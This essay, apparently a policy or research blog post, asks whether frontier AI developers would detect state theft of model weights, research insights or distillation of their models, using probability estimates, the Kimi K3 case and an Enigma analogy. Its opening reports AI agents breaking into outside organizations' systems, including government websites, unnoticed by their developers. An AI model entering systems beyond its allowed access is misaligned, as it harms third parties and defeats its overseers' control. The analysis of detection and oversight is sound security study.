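The developers' record in 2026 is less impressive. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had entered other organizations' systems. Outsiders have also noticed incidents that OpenAI apparently had not. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, searches the internet for signs of strange AI behavior. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's report *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية* ("Washington fears Chinese theft of American AI models"), Transluce spotted OpenAI's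 agents breaking into an Australian government health website and trying to enter the sites of two US agencies. OpenAI then confirmed the incidents.

OpenAI was running the agents, while Transluce had to work from traces on the internet. That is only moderately good evidence for the fourth premise, because a company that fails to notice what its software does elsewhere might still notice an intruder copying its weights. It presumably guards those more closely than its test agents.

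AI tools may not settle whether a developer would notice a theft either. Tests of AI on security logs have had mixed results, and intruders can use AI too. The developer does have the advantage of using its best model before anyone else, but it loses that advantage if the model is stolen.

Outsiders have little evidence. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar complains that neither company had been as open as dozens of members of Congress had asked in August. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has since written to five developers. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that he asked about their defenses and every known attempt by China or other adversaries to gain illegal access to their model data. Complete answers would be better evidence on the fourth premise than anything now public.

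### Using a stolen model in secret

A state that stole weights would probably keep them private. Banerjee thinks a state would harm its diplomatic relations by revealing that it had stolen a frontier model, and the developer could identify a public copy with a secret trigger phrase. But even private use requires hardware and people, either of which might expose the thief.

Running a frontier model for the public takes a lot of hardware, but a few hundred intelligence analysts would need much less. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the servers seemed overloaded and the company paused new subscriptions, according to the blog post *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each a copy takes up 2.8 terabytes. Fifteen chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold one copy, and 300 chips could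 hold 20. A country with 14% of the world's high-end computing power could easily hide 300 chips.

Speeding up a whole country's AI research would take far more chips, and outsiders sometimes find out about those. In February 2026 a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. But knowing about the chips doesn't reveal which model is running on them.

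People are probably harder to hide. Suppose that everyone who knows about the theft has a 0.5% chance per year of revealing it to a foreign service. With 20 people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10% per year.

If each of 200 people has an independent 0.5% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is about 63%. The 0.5% is an invented figure, and people in a secret program may be more loyal or more closely watched than it implies. Even if one of them talks to a foreign intelligence service, that service may not tell the developer. Western governments needed 11 years and an unusually placed volunteer to document the Soviet program.

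So the fifth premise is quite strong for a state that gives the stolen model to a small group, and weaker for one that wants the full benefit. The last objection is that this benefit would show up in the thief's own models.

### When a rival suddenly improves

Moonshot's K3 is a useful example because many people found it surprisingly good. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the American lead might have collapsed far faster than expected. Six days after the release, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's best models, to develop K3 (Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026)). Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI model ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American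 ones.

Kratsios did not accuse Moonshot of stealing weights. But suppose that an American developer saw a model like K3 and wondered whether somebody had stolen its own. The rival might have done good independent work, trained on the developer's answers, hired people who knew the methods, or stolen the weights. All four predict a sudden improvement, so the improvement alone hardly helps to choose between them. Say the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival has its weights, and that having them would double the rival's chance of a big improvement in a given year from 20% to 40%. After seeing the improvement, the developer should raise its estimate to

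0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 10%.

The developer should also check that the improvement was sudden. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* reports a preliminary, unofficial score for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so there is less need for a special explanation for K3. Copying is still possible, because it may have helped to produce the trend. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, acknowledges that benchmark data alone can't separate Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation.

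Other observations would help more.

| What the developer might find | Explanation it favors | Why it might mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Millions of questions from accounts tied to the rival | Distillation | The rival may have learned little from the answers, or stolen something as well |
| Dated code and failed experiments that lead up to the new model | Independent work | The rival chooses what to show |
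| A method that appears soon after someone who worked on it changed jobs | Hired staff | The rival may have thought of it first |
| Weights that match the developer's, or the right answer to a trigger phrase | Stolen weights | A thief can avoid both by training a new model |
| Skills that closely match those of an unreleased model | Stolen weights or research | Two teams can have the same idea |
| Weakness at the tasks that the developer's public model refuses | Distillation | The rival may not have cared about those tasks |

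The last row may apply to K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, measured how well K3 could write attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser. K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

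The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Fable refuses to help with hacking, so a model trained on its answers would see few good examples, an idea that *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* also discusses. If so, the gap is mild evidence against stolen weights, because a thief could have trained the refusals away and learned from Fable's hacking skills. But the tests were preliminary, and Moonshot may have put its effort elsewhere.

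Developers can examine K3 directly, because Moonshot has released its weights and a technical report (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). They could recognize a slightly altered copy of their own model. It would be much harder to detect the theft if the thief ran the stolen model in private and trained a new one on its answers. The new model would have its own design and look like the product of ordinary distillation, except that the developer's logs would contain no matching questions.

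A developer could look for a model that has clearly learned from the developer's own model without enough customer traffic to explain it. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, so the name can be explained without stolen weights. It is much harder to say whether those exchanges account for everything that Moonshot's models have in common with Claude. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

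### Distillation as the new radar

The German navy had a similar problem when it blamed its U-boat losses on radar, direction finding and spies. Radar and direction finding really were helping to sink U-boats, which made it easy to stop looking for a broken cipher.

Distillation could mislead an AI developer in the same way. Three US agencies have confirmed that it happens, and it can explain a rival's progress without anyone at the developer having to admit to a break-in. A security team that has just found 24,000 fraudulent accounts can use them to explain to the chief executive how the rival caught up. But the accounts don't show that the rival had no other source, just as finding a radar set on a British aircraft didn't show that Enigma was safe.

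The main limit of this comparison is that we know how the German case turned out. People study it because the suspicion was right, and they hear much less about organizations that suspected a leak and were wrong. So Enigma is a good warning about how investigators reason, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen a particular developer's weights.

The German navy and an AI developer also have different ways of checking for a breach. The navy could have learned a lot within a few months by sending false messages. A developer can plant a false detail in its research, but may wait years for a rival to publish something that contains it. But a developer can download a rival's published weights, while Dönitz had no way to inspect Bletchley Park.

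AI developers are also less confident in their defenses. Anthropic, for example, does not promise to stop a determined intelligence service, which should make its staff more willing to suspect a theft.

Finally, the Enigma leak continued for as long as Germany used the machine in the same way, so recognizing the leak would have stopped most of the damage. A developer that discovers the theft of a finished model can't take the weights back, but it can warn others and close the route the thieves used before the next model is ready.

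### What silence shows

The earlier calculation for an organization that finds no spy in a year also works for a developer that has seen no sign of theft. If *p* is the chance of theft before looking and *d* is the chance that the developer would have detected it, then the chance of theft after seeing nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 30% and *d* = 50%, that is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. Nobody knows the right value of *p*, so the 30% is only an illustration, and the table includes two other values.

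| Chance of detecting a theft | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Two people can look at the same year without a detected theft and reach opposite conclusions about whether one occurred. They may disagree more about whether the developer's logs would have shown a theft than about China.

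The public should draw a weaker conclusion than the developer, because a developer may notice a theft and say nothing. If it would detect half of all thefts and announce half of those, the public would hear about only a quarter. Someone who initially put the probability of a theft at 30% should then lower it only to about 24% after hearing of none.

A developer can also roughly measure *d*. Without telling its security staff, it could hire a red team to copy a dummy file as large as its weights. If every value of *d* seemed equally likely before the tests, the best estimate after five of them is (detections + 1) / 7. Five detections would give an estimate of 86%, and a quiet year would then lower the chance of theft from 30% to about 6%. No detections would give an estimate of 14%, and a quiet year would lower the chance only to about 27%. An intelligence service is likely to be better than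 a hired red team, so five detections should reassure the developer less than those numbers suggest. Failing to detect any of the five copies would be a bad sign however good the red team was.

### Weights, insights and distillation

For weights, the answer depends mostly on the developer. A developer that keeps them on a few servers, limits outgoing traffic and has somebody check every unusual transfer would probably notice an outside intruder copying a terabyte. I would guess it belongs around the middle row of the table or a little below the bottom one, though no public drill results support that guess. A developer that watches only its total traffic could easily miss a slow theft, and both kinds of developer could miss an employee who works for a foreign service. After a year with no sign of theft, a careful developer can reasonably think its weights are probably safe, but it shouldn't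 claim to know that they are.

A developer would probably not know if its research insights were stolen, because an idea can leave in a conversation. The top row seems about right, though it may be too generous for theft by word of mouth. A developer that sees no suspicious downloads has learned very little about whether its research has leaked. It needs some other reason to believe that rivals don't have its methods if it acts on that assumption.

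Developers already know about distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models that Chinese firms targeted. The largest reported campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, 2026, which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in June, at most ten weeks after the earliest activity it reported. But the campaign used almost 25,000 accounts, which averaged about 26 exchanges each per day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a campaign with only 25 such accounts might never attract attention.

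A developer is therefore likely to notice large-scale distillation, though perhaps only after the copier has what it wanted. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours.
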